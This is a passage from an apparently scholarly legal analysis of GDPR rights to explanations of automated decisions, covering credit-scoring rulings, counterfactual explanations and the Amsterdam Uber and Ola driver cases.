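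A controller cannot end a dispute simply by supplying more information once the case is under way. In December 2025, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2025) ruled on a controller that had done this and argued that there was nothing left to decide. The data protection authority, which had brought the appeal, considered even the expanded answer incomplete. The court refused to drop the case, because it could not tell whether the answer was sufficient without deciding what Article 15(1)(h) requires.

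PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* (2026) reports that the same court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, held in June 2026 that general economic statistics do not become personal data merely because an agency uses them to calculate a score. A consumer had argued that an agency's statistical criteria were personal data about him because it had selected them by his age and place of residence. The court accepted that a score is personal data, and left open whether the agency must disclose the statistics under Article 15(1)(h).

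This open question has become more important because the Court of Justice referred people who want to check the accuracy of their data to the general right of access, which covers only personal data. If the statistics fall outside that right, a customer can see that the agency has her correct age and address, but she can learn what it assumes about people of that age in that area only as part of an explanation under Article 15(1)(h).

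German courts have drawn quite different conclusions from the ruling. The most precise order is in LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a regional court judgment issued in April, two months after the ruling. A woman had applied to one bank after another for loans of around 2,500 or 3,000 euros, and all had refused. The court quoted the standard from C-203/22 and found that SCHUFA's answers did not show which data had affected her scores, in which direction or how strongly. It ordered SCHUFA to state, for every item of data it had used, what the score would have been without that item.

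The Bayreuth judges anticipated a problem with this method. If a scoring rule deducts three points for any number of missed payments, a customer with two would learn that leaving out either one doesn't change her score, and might conclude that neither mattered. The judges therefore required SCHUFA to group similar items and state what the score would be without the whole group. Their order is a workable version of the Court of Justice's idea of varying the data, and SCHUFA can comply without publishing its formula. The customer still doesn't learn from it which score the bank would have accepted.

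OLG Bamberg's *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026) is much more restrictive. In this January 2026 order, the higher regional court announced that it intended to reject an appeal by a claimant who suspected that he had missed out on a flat because of a poor score. The court found no sign that the score had decided the matter. It added that even in a case under Article 22, a credit agency would not have to reveal all its processing steps and algorithms. For this it cited the Advocate General's opinion in SCHUFA, without mentioning C-203/22.

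The Bamberg judges' statement about algorithms is correct but incomplete. The Court of Justice does not require their disclosure either, but it rejected formulas and step-by-step descriptions because they explain too little to the person concerned, and it required the controller to provide a more useful explanation instead. A court that overlooks this requirement could approve the kind of general answer that CK received. The Bamberg judges' remark did not affect the outcome, because they had already found that Article 22 did not apply.

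The Court of Justice wanted people to understand a decision so that they could contest it, but the Bayreuth judges also found that SCHUFA had no procedure for contesting a score, a problem that a better explanation would not solve. Customers could dispute individual entries and have them corrected or deleted, but they could not put their point of view on the score itself to a person at SCHUFA who could change it.

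## Counterfactual explanations: a test of one form of explanation

The Court of Justice suggested in C-203/22 that a credit agency might satisfy Article 15 with a counterfactual explanation, a statement of how far a change in the customer's data would have led to a different result. Since the Court requires explanations mainly so that people can contest decisions, a counterfactual should be good enough only if it helps them do so. That depends largely on which counterfactual the controller picks.

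In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell recommended counterfactuals to help people understand a decision, find grounds to contest it, and see what to change before they apply again. They wanted controllers to go further than the law requires and give counterfactuals for favourable decisions as well as refusals, even when a human had taken part in the decision.

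### How the method finds a counterfactual

The method takes a trained model, f, and a person's data, x. It then searches for altered data, x′, that make this sum as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the result the person wants, such as a passing score, and f(x′) is the result the model would give for the altered data. The first part of the sum measures the gap between the two. The second part, d(x, x′), is the distance between the person's real data and the altered data. The number λ sets the weight of the first part. If λ is low, the search tends to find tiny changes that leave the person just short of approval, so the program keeps raising λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

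Training a model means adjusting its weights until it fits the data. The search for a counterfactual keeps the weights fixed and adjusts one person's data, so a controller can use the same software for both. The customer sees only a sentence stating the result, even if the model has millions of parameters. Running the search from several random starting points can produce several counterfactuals.

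The distance needs a common scale, because a change of one year and a change of one euro are not comparable. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell suggested dividing each change by the median absolute deviation (MAD) of that item, a measure of how much it usually varies between people, and adding up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The letter k stands for each item of data in turn. Suppose five applicants earn 20,000, 25,000, 30,000, 40,000 and 80,000 euros. The median is 30,000, the distances from it are 10,000, 5,000, 0, 10,000 and 50,000, and the median of those distances is 10,000. A raise of 10,000 euros therefore counts as a distance of one, and the high earner has little effect on the scale. Adding up absolute changes rather than their squares also tends to produce counterfactuals that change only one or two items.

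*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* tests the method on data about American law students. A small neural network with 941 weights predicted first-year grades from a student's race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, with 0 as the average prediction. One white student had a grade average of 2.7, an exam score of 18.3 and a prediction of −0.57. To raise the prediction to 0, the method with an ordinary squared distance proposed a grade average of 8.4, about twice the normal American maximum. With the scaled distance, it left the grade average unchanged and proposed an exam score of 34.9.

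For a Black student with an exam score of 28 and a prediction of −0.77, the program's counterfactual changed her score to 33.5 and her race to white. This showed that the network treated her differently because of her race, which could be evidence of discrimination. But the white students' counterfactuals left race unchanged, although the network had used it for them too. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell warned that an item left unchanged in a counterfactual may still have been relevant.

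### A worked credit refusal

The same problem can arise with a much simpler model. Imagine a lender that calculates a score as follows and requires at least 60 points:

Score = 20 + income in thousands of euros + 2 × years at address − 10 × missed payments

An applicant earns 30,000 euros, has lived at her address for one year and has one missed payment on file. She scores 20 + 30 + 2 − 10 = 42, and the lender refuses her.

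She would reach 60 if her income were 48,000 euros, or if she had lived at her address for ten years. Deleting the missed payment would bring her only to 52, which is too low to get the loan. A counterfactual that changes a single item will therefore involve her income or her address, but never the missed payment.

Now suppose that the missed payment was someone else's. She has a good reason to contest the decision, but nothing in the explanation points her to it. The lender could reply that the mistake made no difference, since she would still have failed with 52 points. That reply would be wrong if the lender had also recorded her address incorrectly and she had really lived there for five years. Correcting the address alone would give her 50 points, but correcting both mistakes would give her exactly 60.

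A counterfactual that changes two items could reveal the missed payment, for example "You would have succeeded without the missed payment and with an income of 38,000 euros." Whether the program selects this one depends on the scale it uses to measure distance. If 12,000 euros of income and five years at an address each count as a distance of one, then raising her income by 18,000 euros is a distance of 1.5, and adding nine years at her address is a distance of 1.8.

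The lender also needs a scale for missed payments. If more than half of its applicants have none, the median absolute deviation is zero and the formula would divide by zero, so someone has to choose a number. If one missed payment counts as a distance of one, deleting it and adding 8,000 euros of income comes to 1.67, and the program will return a counterfactual that changes only income. If two missed payments count as a distance of one, the same combination comes to 1.17, and the nearest counterfactual includes the deletion. The applicant therefore learns of the mistake under the second scale but not the first, and she will never see which was used.

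Other forms of explanation would give her different arguments:

| What the lender tells her | What she could argue | What she still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| The formula, her data and the pass mark | The record is wrong, ten points is too much for one missed payment, or the lender miscalculated | Why the lender chose these weights |
| The weights only | The record is wrong, and it cost her as much as 10,000 euros of income would have gained her | Whether a correction would change the result |
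| A list of reasons: low income, short time at address, a missed payment | The record is wrong | How much each reason counted |
| A counterfactual: approval at 48,000 euros | The lender has understated her income, or demands too much | That the missed payment counted at all |

The formula is the most useful explanation here because anyone can use it to calculate the score. The Court of Justice had good reason to say that a formula is not enough by itself, since most scoring models are harder to read than this one. But for a simple score, the formula may be the best explanation available.

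A list of reasons is less precise than a counterfactual but more likely to lead the applicant to a mistake. American lenders already have to provide such a list. In *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) quote the rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which requires specific principal reasons for a refusal and does not let a lender say only that the applicant's score was too low. They think this rules out any system whose main factors the lender cannot isolate. But a lender that gives only two reasons could still choose income and address, which might not lead the applicant to the mistake.

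### When the lender chooses the explanation

The applicant in this example depends on the lender to pick a helpful counterfactual, but the lender would rather avoid a dispute. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) made this conflict of interest its main objection three years before the Court's ruling. The paper examined "post-hoc" explanations, which a separate program produces after a complex model has made its decision. These can work well when everyone wants the same thing, as when engineers look for faults in their own model. But a lender that expects an applicant to use the explanation against it has a reason to choose one that gives her little to dispute.

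In one test on a public German credit dataset with 20 items per person, an ordinary complex model yielded more than 100 different counterfactuals for each individual. All of them could be true, so a bank would have many to choose from. C-203/22 requires the controller to describe the procedure it "actually applied", but this does little to stop a lender from choosing the least useful counterfactual.

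Counterfactuals also depend on the choice of model. Bordt and colleagues generated counterfactuals for a typical person in the credit data using one kind of model, then tested them on another that had reached the same decision about that person. Fewer than half changed the second model's decision. On a medical dataset, a linear model had many counterfactuals that changed only one item, while a different model with a similarly low error rate had none. A lender choosing between two equally accurate models may therefore also be choosing what it will later have to tell people.

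Explanations that rank the influence of each input were no more stable. Bordt and colleagues applied four such methods to one person's result from a model with twelve inputs. According to one method, the first input contributed strongly, while according to another, the ninth had the most influence. They argued that a complex model generally has no single true reason for its result, so an outsider cannot show that any one plausible explanation is correct.

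These experiments show that a lender could steer its explanations without lying, but they do not show how often lenders do it, because Bordt and colleagues worked with public datasets and not with banks' letters to customers. Their conclusion that such explanations are "either trivial or harmful" in a dispute is too strong. If a lender tells an applicant that it would have approved her on an income of 48,000 euros and she was already earning that much, she has a very good argument, whatever the lender's motives.

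They expected much of their criticism not to apply to models that people can understand directly, but they knew of no research that had tested this in a dispute. The worked example supports them only in part. Its formula is as simple as a credit score can be, yet the lender can still choose between a counterfactual about income and one about the applicant's address. With a simple model, though, the lender can disclose the whole rule, which leaves it much less to choose from.

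### What legal experts made of the explanations

In a study by State and colleagues, legal experts judged counterfactuals alongside other explanations of a fictional bank's decisions. The researchers trained a model on credit data from southern Germany, and it classified about 82% of cases correctly. They then contacted around thirty specialists in the GDPR and automated decisions. Those who completed the questionnaire answered as if they were the bank's legal adviser. In follow-up interviews, the researchers also asked for personal opinions.

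Each participant saw a chart of how much each item affected the model's results overall, and two of three explanations of an individual refusal. The three were a chart of how each item had affected that customer's result, a pair of if-then rules, and a table with two counterfactuals generated by the program DiCE. Participants judged the same types of explanation twice, once for a customer the model had correctly classed as high-risk and once for a customer it had misclassified.

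Six of the nine participants saw the counterfactual table. A small majority of them thought it would let a customer contest the decision, but most found it unclear for an average consumer and unsuitable for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair. One wrote that "the consumer is empowered to verify that their data are entered correctly", while another thought the explanation would make a customer happy but did not help assess the risk of discrimination.

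That division fits the worked example. A counterfactual can prompt someone to check the data it mentions, but it doesn't show whether the lender had a good reason to use those data or to weight them as it did. In the interviews, some experts asked for a justification of the decision as well as an account of how the model reached it. Their judgments hardly differed between the correct refusal and the mistaken one.

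A small majority among six people is weak evidence. State and colleagues also assumed that the bank gave its explanations voluntarily and truthfully, which sets aside the problem that worried Bordt and colleagues. Nobody in the study had been refused a loan or tried to have a refusal overturned. More generally, a 2021 survey by Keane and others, cited by State and colleagues, found that researchers had tested only 21% of counterfactual methods on people.

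### Evidence that a particular decision is wrong

A customer may understand a counterfactual perfectly and still be unable to show that the lender should have approved her. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, traced this to a confusion between two aims. A customer who wants to do better next time accepts the refusal and asks what to change, whereas one who contests it thinks the lender has misjudged her as she is now. A counterfactual is a natural answer to the first customer but helps the second only indirectly.

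A counterfactual explanation can help someone contest a decision if she adds a principle, such as that very similar people should receive the same decision. Suppose a lender refuses her at an income of 47,000 euros but would have approved an otherwise identical applicant at 48,000. If the principle applies, one of the two decisions must be wrong. But the mistake could be the approval, in which case her refusal is correct. Freiesleben and colleagues proved that a counterfactual combined with this principle shows only that an error exists somewhere near her case. The principle also does not always apply, since a lender may rightly refuse a 17-year-old and accept an 18-year-old who is otherwise the same.

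They proposed three kinds of evidence that could justify overturning a decision. The simplest is proof that the lender used wrong data and that the correct data would have produced a different result. To find this out, a person needs to know which of her data the lender used. She also needs what they call "what-if access", the ability to enter alternative values and see what the model predicts. In the worked example, the applicant could enter zero missed payments and see a prediction of 52, then also correct her address and see 60.

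On this test, correcting a wrong record is not enough to overturn the refusal if it raises her score only from 42 to 52. That seems right if the lender must apply its own rule exactly, but the test is too narrow to cover everything that contesting a decision involves. She is entitled to the correction anyway, and it would leave her 8 points short instead of 18, which could matter to a human reviewer with the authority to depart from the score.

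The second kind of evidence is disagreement between equally good models. A lender can usually train many models on the same data that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about some applicants. If 12 of 20 such models would refuse an applicant and 8 would approve her, at least 8 must be wrong about her, because either all the refusals or all the approvals are mistaken. Freiesleben and colleagues think the lender should tell her about this disagreement. It would be a good reason to ask for a careful human review, but it has the same weakness they found in counterfactuals. It doesn't show which group of models is wrong, so her refusal could still be correct.

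The third is new information that the model never considered, such as large savings. Freiesleben and colleagues proved that considering more evidence does not increase the expected number of wrong decisions, provided that the lender makes the best possible prediction from what it knows. The lender will rarely have a model that includes the new fact, so the applicant has to persuade a person that it matters. Counterfactuals can't help with this because they only vary the data that the model already uses.

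Freiesleben and colleagues said the GDPR arguably already gives people rights to all three kinds of evidence. Their argument is fairly good for new information, because Article 22(3) lets people express their point of view. It is weaker for what-if access and for disagreement between models, where they relied partly on recital 71, and C-203/22 did not grant a general right to test an explanation. They also left out people who contest a decision because they object to the lender's values. The three kinds of evidence are not designed for an applicant who thinks ten points is an unfair penalty for one missed payment.

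### The case for counterfactuals

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell anticipated some of these objections. They acknowledged that a single counterfactual might mention only correct data that the person cannot change and leave out data she could have amended. They proposed giving people several different counterfactuals. In the worked example, a varied set could easily include one that removes the missed payment and raises income to 38,000 euros.

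This answers the objection only if someone other than the lender's programmer decides what counts as varied. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell left the choice of distance measure and the requirements for a sufficient set to later research, and expected reasonable limits on how many counterfactuals a controller must provide. A lender with more than 100 available could give three similar ones about income and technically have provided several. A regulator could require the set to cover every item that lowered the person's score, which would reveal the missed payment.

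They also ignored the links between different items of data, on the grounds that one important use of counterfactuals is to guide people towards mistakes in their records, and a mistake in one entry need not affect any other. This was their reply to critics who may object that a counterfactual about income alone is unrealistic, because someone who changes jobs to earn more might also move house. It is a good defence of counterfactuals as a way to check data, but it also makes it more serious when a counterfactual omits a wrong record.

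Their proposal did not require counterfactuals to reveal everything. They thought statistical analysis of many decisions was the best way to find systematic bias, and doubted that any explanation of individual decisions could do it. They also expected counterfactuals to disclose less about trade secrets and other people's data than a full account of the model would. A controller that can explain a decision without revealing protected material has less reason to send the customer to an authority or court first.

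A lender can also fill some of the gaps with little effort by combining explanations. Loredan describes general and individual explanations as complementary, and the experts in the study by State and colleagues also leaned towards a combination. If the lender in the worked example told every applicant that it considers income, time at address and missed payments, the woman it refused would know to check all three. She would then learn from the counterfactual how far she was from approval.

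Researchers disagree least about letting people query the model themselves. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell suggested an online interface through which individuals or independent auditors could request counterfactuals. Controllers would have to compute these when they made the decision or keep a copy of the model they had used. Freiesleben and colleagues wanted people to enter values of their own choosing. Bordt and colleagues thought an examiner who could query a model should ignore the lender's explanations and test the model's decisions directly. An expert may well prefer that, but a customer who has been refused once and has no statistical training would probably still want a one-sentence explanation to start from.

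The Bayreuth court's item-by-item order against SCHUFA would limit the lender's choice in another way. Under such an order, the applicant in the worked example would learn that she would have scored 52 without the missed payment, even though that would not have got her the loan. The Court of Justice's phrase "a different result" can cover a different score as well as a different decision, so C-203/22 does not prevent a national court from asking for both. She would then learn that the missed payment had lowered her score by 10 points and that she had needed 18 more points to get the loan.

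## Uber and Ola drivers in the Amsterdam courts

A ride-hailing driver may face hundreds of automated decisions in a week, whereas a refused borrower usually faces one. Software offers drivers passengers, sets fares, averages ratings and looks for signs of fraud, and it may lead to a pay deduction or the closure of a driver's account. Drivers for Uber and its Indian competitor Ola went to court in Amsterdam to find out how these systems worked. They mostly lost in 2021 and mostly won on appeal in April 2023, nearly two years before the Court of Justice decided C-203/22. A judge later ordered Uber to pay 584,000 euros because it had given two of the drivers too little information after the appeal.

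The drivers had the support of the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), a British union for people who work through apps, and Worker Info Exchange (WIE), a non-profit led by the former Uber driver James Farrar that helps workers obtain the data companies hold about them. Most of the drivers worked in Britain, but they sued in the Netherlands because Uber and Ola ran their European businesses through Dutch companies. The drivers themselves were the applicants because each had to use their own right of access under Article 15.

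According to UK Human Rights Blog (2021), the Ola drivers asked for their personal data in a common electronic format, the names of those who would receive it, and information about automated decisions, including profiling. Until then, Ola had published only general information in a privacy statement.

The union's first success came in a separate case that Uber did not contest. On 24 February 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Uber to reinstate six drivers and pay 150,000 euros in fines and compensation (ITV News, *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud*, 2021). The court held that the dismissals were solely automated and should be annulled, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). Uber said it had learned of the case only in April and blamed the union's lawyers for not following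 proper procedure. A Dutch court that hears only one side normally accepts that side's account of the facts, so this judgment is weak evidence of how Uber made its decisions.

### The judgments of March 2021

On 11 March 2021 the same court decided three cases that the companies did contest. Four drivers wanted to know why Uber had closed their accounts for alleged fraud. Another group wanted the data Uber held on them and information about how it matched drivers with passengers. Three drivers brought similar claims against Ola.

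According to *March 2021*, a summary in the WageIndicator foundation's collection of labour law cases, Uber told the court that its risk team used software to detect possible fraud but closed an account only if two employees agreed. The court accepted this as meaningful human intervention, so Uber did not have to explain the logic of its fraud detection, but it had to disclose the data on the alleged fraud. Those data may be more useful to a driver facing a specific accusation than a description of the software, because they can show which trips Uber objected to.

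The court also sided with Uber on matching. Uber's "batched matching" system groups nearby drivers and passengers and looks for the best pairs within each group, without human involvement. The law firm De Clercq reports that the judges expected this to have some influence on the contract between Uber and a driver, but not enough to count as a significant effect.

Ola used an algorithm to impose penalties and deductions on drivers' earnings, and the court held that one such deduction was a solely automated decision. Ola had to tell the driver the main criteria for the decision and the part they had played. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) noted that no Dutch court had recognised a right to this kind of explanation before. The effect on the driver was easy to see because the deduction took a known amount from his pay. The court held that Ola's other systems did not make solely automated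 decisions, but it still ordered Ola to disclose drivers' fraud scores, their earning profiles and data from a surveillance system.

### How the outcome changed on appeal

The drivers appealed, and on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed most of these findings in three judgments. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) lists the processes that the court treated as automated decisions: assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, calculating fraud scores and closing accounts on suspicion of fraud.

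| System | District Court, 2021 | Court of Appeal, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's account closures for suspected fraud | Not solely automated; Uber must disclose the data behind the accusation | Solely automated for three of the four drivers; Uber must also explain the logic |
| Uber's matching of rides | Automated, but without a significant effect; no explanation | Solely automated decision; Uber must explain it |
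| Uber's driver ratings | Uber must disclose data on individual ratings | Solely automated decision; Uber must explain it |
| Ola's fraud scores and earning profiles | Not solely automated decisions; Ola must disclose the scores, profiles and data | Ola must also explain how it uses them |
| Ola's penalty deductions | Solely automated decision; Ola must state the main criteria | The drivers had already won this point in 2021 |

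The Court of Appeal held that Article 15(1)(h) covers only solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It could therefore order Uber to explain its matching only if matching affected drivers significantly. The District Court had found that it did not. The Court of Appeal disagreed, and its view is more convincing. A driver loses little by missing one 10-euro ride, but the same software assigns all the rides and so strongly influences the driver's monthly earnings.

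Its view does make the right to contest harder to apply. A person can reasonably review an account closure, but not every ride that went to another driver. A driver who thinks the matching is unfair would have to dispute the rule behind it or a pattern of results, which requires different information. Knowing why one ride went to someone else would hardly help, but knowing that the system takes cancelled trips into account might.

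### Why the review by Uber's staff did not count

Uber again argued that its staff had made the decisions to close accounts. It said its risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand after receiving a signal of possible fraud. The Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown this to be "much more than a purely symbolic act".

Uber's own privacy statement counted against the company, because it said that Uber made an automated decision when it deactivated users it had identified as having engaged in fraud. Uber had also described how its software looks for suspicious behaviour, such as a driver cancelling many rides in a short time. According to Biber, the court found that this amounted to profiling, because the software used drivers' data to evaluate their reliability and behaviour.

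The messages to the drivers did not help Uber's case either, because they were very general and mentioned no specific conduct. An employee who had studied a driver's trips should have been able to say which ones looked fraudulent. The vague messages left Uber without any record from the time of the decision of what its staff had considered, though they do not prove that nobody reviewed the trips, since a company might withhold its reasons to avoid an argument.

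Uber had no personal contact with the drivers and did not hear them before closing their accounts. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the company gave no examples or figures of cases in which the risk team had spoken to a driver after a first warning and temporary block, then used that conversation to decide whether to close the account permanently. The court seems to have wanted evidence that the review could change the result. Reviewers who always confirm what the software has flagged may be carefully checking a very accurate system, or they may be approving whatever appears on their screens. Figures on how often they disagree with the software would help to distinguish the two.

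The EU regulators' guidelines require a reviewer to have the authority and competence to change a decision. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, reports that Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information or authority to change one. The District Court relied on the number of people involved and their agreement, but agreement between two employees adds little if both see only the software's warning. The Court of Appeal instead asked what those people knew and could do.

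The location of the risk team also played a part, according to Biber. It is hard to see why location alone would matter, because an employee in Kraków can telephone a driver in London. It may have mattered because Uber could not point to any such calls.

The Court of Appeal placed the burden of proving human involvement on Uber. This mattered greatly to the drivers, who could not know what happened in Kraków. Some German appeal courts later placed a similar burden on SCHUFA's customers. A company that claims human involvement exempts it from the rules on automated decisions is well placed to record what its staff did, so it seems fair to ask it for those records.

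In SCHUFA, eight months later, the Court of Justice treated the score itself as the decision, so it did not need such evidence. Drivers would benefit if a company responded to the Amsterdam judgment by giving its reviewers more time, information and power, but not if it just had them fill in longer forms.

Uber disputed the finding, telling the trade publication TaxiPoint that people had reviewed the accounts, as the lower court had acknowledged. It also said the rulings concerned only a few drivers whose accounts it had closed between 2018 and 2020 in very specific circumstances. Uber is partly right about the rulings' limited scope. Its failure to prove meaningful review in three cases does not establish that it never reviews cases properly, and the Court of Appeal rejected the fourth driver's request.

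### Factors, weights and reasons

For the systems that the Court of Appeal treated as solely automated, the companies had to disclose the factors they had taken into account and, in the court's words, "their respective 'weighting' at an aggregate level". In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, an annotation of all three judgments, Metikoš (2023) adds that the information had to be complete enough for drivers to understand the reasons for the decision. The WageIndicator summary of the case on matching and ratings says the information was also meant to let drivers challenge the decision.

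The phrase about weighting comes from the regulators' guidelines, where it describes "general information", and it suits a system-level explanation. "The reasons for the decision" suggests a decision-level explanation instead, and the difference can matter to a driver accused of fraud.

In a hypothetical example, a company's software uses three signals of fraud. Across all drivers, cancelled trips account for 70% of the fraud score on average, unusual GPS positions for 20%, and the use of two accounts on one phone for 10%. The software flags one man only because his brother, who is also a driver, sometimes logs in on his phone. If the company tells him only the average weights, he will probably collect evidence about his cancellations. He can clear up the misunderstanding only if he learns that the shared phone triggered the warning.

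Metikoš thinks the court arguably required a real explanation of the decision. That reading gives the second requirement some purpose, since a driver can know every average weight without understanding why the company closed his account. Metikoš also says the court appeared to follow scholars who derive a right to an explanation from the right to contest. Wachter and colleagues had thought courts unlikely to read Article 15 so broadly, but the Amsterdam judges did so without waiting for guidance from the EU's Court of Justice.

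A driver in Amsterdam could now use the Court of Justice's ruling in C-203/22 to learn about the shared phone, and these Amsterdam judgments to learn how much cancellations generally count.

The Court of Appeal also held that PDF files did not satisfy the separate GDPR right to data portability, which requires data in a "structured, common, and machine-readable form". A driver can check a few trips in a PDF, but a union comparing thousands of trips by many drivers needs machine-readable data. Such a comparison might reveal a pattern in pay or matching that no individual explanation would show.

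### Drivers whose cases a person had reviewed

The Court of Appeal interpreted the required content of an explanation broadly but limited who could have one. It acknowledged that the Dutch text of Article 15(1)(h), read literally, could also cover partly automated decisions. It chose a narrower reading based on the English and French versions, the references to Article 22 and the regulators' guidelines.

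Metikoš criticises each step. The English words "at least in those cases" can refer to automated decision-making in general, and the French text is equally ambiguous. The guidelines confirm that people have a right to information about solely automated decisions, but do not expressly exclude that right for other decisions. He prefers the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for information about a decision that was not fully automated.

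His linguistic objections are good, but they show only that the broad reading is possible. He also conceded that the court's position was understandable. The approach he preferred has lost support in Austria since the Supreme Administrative Court's ruling of June 2026.

The practical objection to the narrow reading is stronger. Under that reading, a company that adds a genuine human reviewer no longer has to explain the software that started the case. The driver gets a proper review without the information he needs to persuade the reviewer. If the software wrongly treats a shared phone as evidence of fraud, a conscientious employee may repeat the mistake, and the driver will not know what to deny. The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 addresses this problem for platform workers by also covering decisions that automated systems support but do not make.

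### Trade secrets and the purpose of the requests

Uber and Ola argued that an explanation would reveal trade secrets and help people evade fraud detection. The Dutch act that implements the GDPR allows a controller to refuse access to protect the rights and freedoms of others, but only as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The Court of Appeal held that withholding everything was neither necessary nor proportionate. Metikoš explains that the companies could protect their secrets by disclosing only part of the information.

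Fountain Court Chambers (2023), one of whose barristers advised the drivers' lawyer, reports that the court weighed the companies' interest in secrecy against the harm that unexplained dismissals and disciplinary measures did to workers. The companies had some reason to worry about evasion. If drivers learn that the software flags anyone who cancels eight rides in an hour, dishonest drivers will stop at seven. But a company can disclose that it counts cancellations, and roughly how much weight they carry overall, without revealing the exact threshold. This gives drivers some basis for contesting a decision.

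This may be too little for an honest driver who cancelled seven trips but is warned for eight. He would want to know the threshold and see the eighth trip. The court did not hold that thresholds are always secret, and his right to his own data should at least let him check the list of trips. If the company still refused to reveal the threshold, an authority or court could now decide under C-203/22 whether it must.

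Uber also argued that the drivers were abusing the right of access because they and their union wanted the data for other purposes, such as clarifying their position under employment law and gathering evidence against the company. The District Court rejected this defence in 2021. People do not have to give reasons for an access request, and the court held that an additional interest in the data did not make the request abusive. The 2023 orders left that result in place.

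The court's answer fits the purpose of Article 15, since a person who wants to check whether a company is treating her lawfully is often already in a dispute with it. In October 2023 the Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion in *FT v DW* (C-307/22), where a patient wanted a copy of his dental records to prepare a claim against his dentist. Turki warns that the European Commission's pending proposal to amend the GDPR could revive the defence by giving employers more grounds to resist access requests.

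### The penalty payments

A Dutch civil court can attach a daily penalty to an order, which the losing party must pay to the winner for as long as it fails to comply. The drivers invoked this penalty after receiving Uber's response to the judgment on account closures. On 5 October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had not complied for two of them, one from Britain and one from Portugal. At 4,000 euros a day, the penalties had reached 584,000 euros, or 146 days' worth. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), a record kept by an EU agency, gives the same figures.

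The best account of what Uber had withheld comes from the drivers' side, in ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. Uber had sent the two drivers more information about the human review, which the Court of Appeal had called symbolic, but nothing about the automated part of the decision, including the profiling, the factors and the logic. Uber argued that the decisions had not been automated after all, and repeated that it needed to protect its security and trade secrets.

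The judge refused to reopen the first question, because the Court of Appeal had already answered it. She also refused to suspend or cap the penalties, because a high, uncapped amount could give Uber enough incentive to comply. She thought Uber might be deliberately withholding information to avoid giving insight into its business and revenue model, but she did not find this as a fact.

Uber's response shows how a company can answer at length without explaining the decision. If it insists that its employees made the decision, it can describe their procedure in detail and consider its duty met, while the driver still does not know which factors counted against him in the software's assessment. The court could detect this easily because the appeal judgment had specified which part of the process was automated. If that judgment had only ordered "meaningful information", as the Austrian court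 in effect did in CK's case, the drivers might have had to argue that point again.

The daily penalty also gave the two drivers a much stronger position than CK had in Vienna. But someone had to take Uber back to court and show that its answer was inadequate, and few drivers could have done so without support from a union and WIE. No later published ruling appears to settle whether the two men received a full explanation.

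### What the drivers did with their data

The appeal on account closures concerned information, so winning it did not restore the drivers' accounts. They gained a right to the reasons, which they could use to contest the closures or seek compensation. They also established that Uber has to prove its claims of human review. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber over automated suspensions and closures of drivers' accounts, Reuters' *Netherlands* (2026) reported.

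Drivers also used access requests to build a case about pay. In 2026 Stichting WIE International, a foundation connected with this campaign, brought a collective action against Uber in the Netherlands. An extract from its writ, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, defines the group as everyone who has completed at least one Uber trip as a driver since 1 December 2020 in the Netherlands, Belgium, Germany, France, Poland, Romania or the United Kingdom. The foundation claims that Uber breaches Article 22 by setting drivers' pay and allocating rides automatically without a valid exception. This action goes further than the earlier cases because the foundation is asking the court to stop the decisions, not just make Uber explain them.

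The economic consultancy Oxera made a preliminary estimate of the drivers' losses from trip data that the foundation had obtained through access requests. In the Dutch dataset, 48% of drivers earned less per hour after the change in Uber's system, with an average loss of 7,508 euros a year. In the British dataset, the share was 66.7% and the average loss 5,337 pounds. The claimant commissioned these figures and no court has tested them. Drivers who request their data may also differ from those who do not.

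Even so, nobody could have made such an estimate from an explanation of a single ride. The trip data can show that a driver's income fell, but not why the system offered a particular fare or gave a ride to someone else. According to the foundation, drivers still do not know exactly which of their data Uber uses, what it infers about them, or how those inferences affect their pay and the rides it offers them.

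## The French drivers' complaint against Uber, and who may act for an affected person

The drivers in the Amsterdam cases had to sue in their own names. A group of French Uber drivers instead relied on a complaint to a supervisory authority, which is free and which an organisation can make for them. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), a human rights organisation, complained on their behalf to the French authority, the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL). More than six years later, on 21 August 2026, the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, announced that it had fined Uber 824,990,000 euros.

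### Three fines from one complaint

The CNIL received the complaint on 12 June 2020. It named 21 drivers, and another 151 joined later, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (2023). That makes 172, though the Dutch authority now gives the total as 171. In September 2020 LDH added a second complaint, about the transfer of drivers' data to the United States. Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, so the CNIL passed the case to the Dutch authority and cooperated with it throughout. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) lists the two earlier fines that resulted from the same case.

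| Decision | Fine | What the Dutch authority found |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2023 | 10 million euros | Uber made it hard for drivers to request their data and told them too little about its processing |
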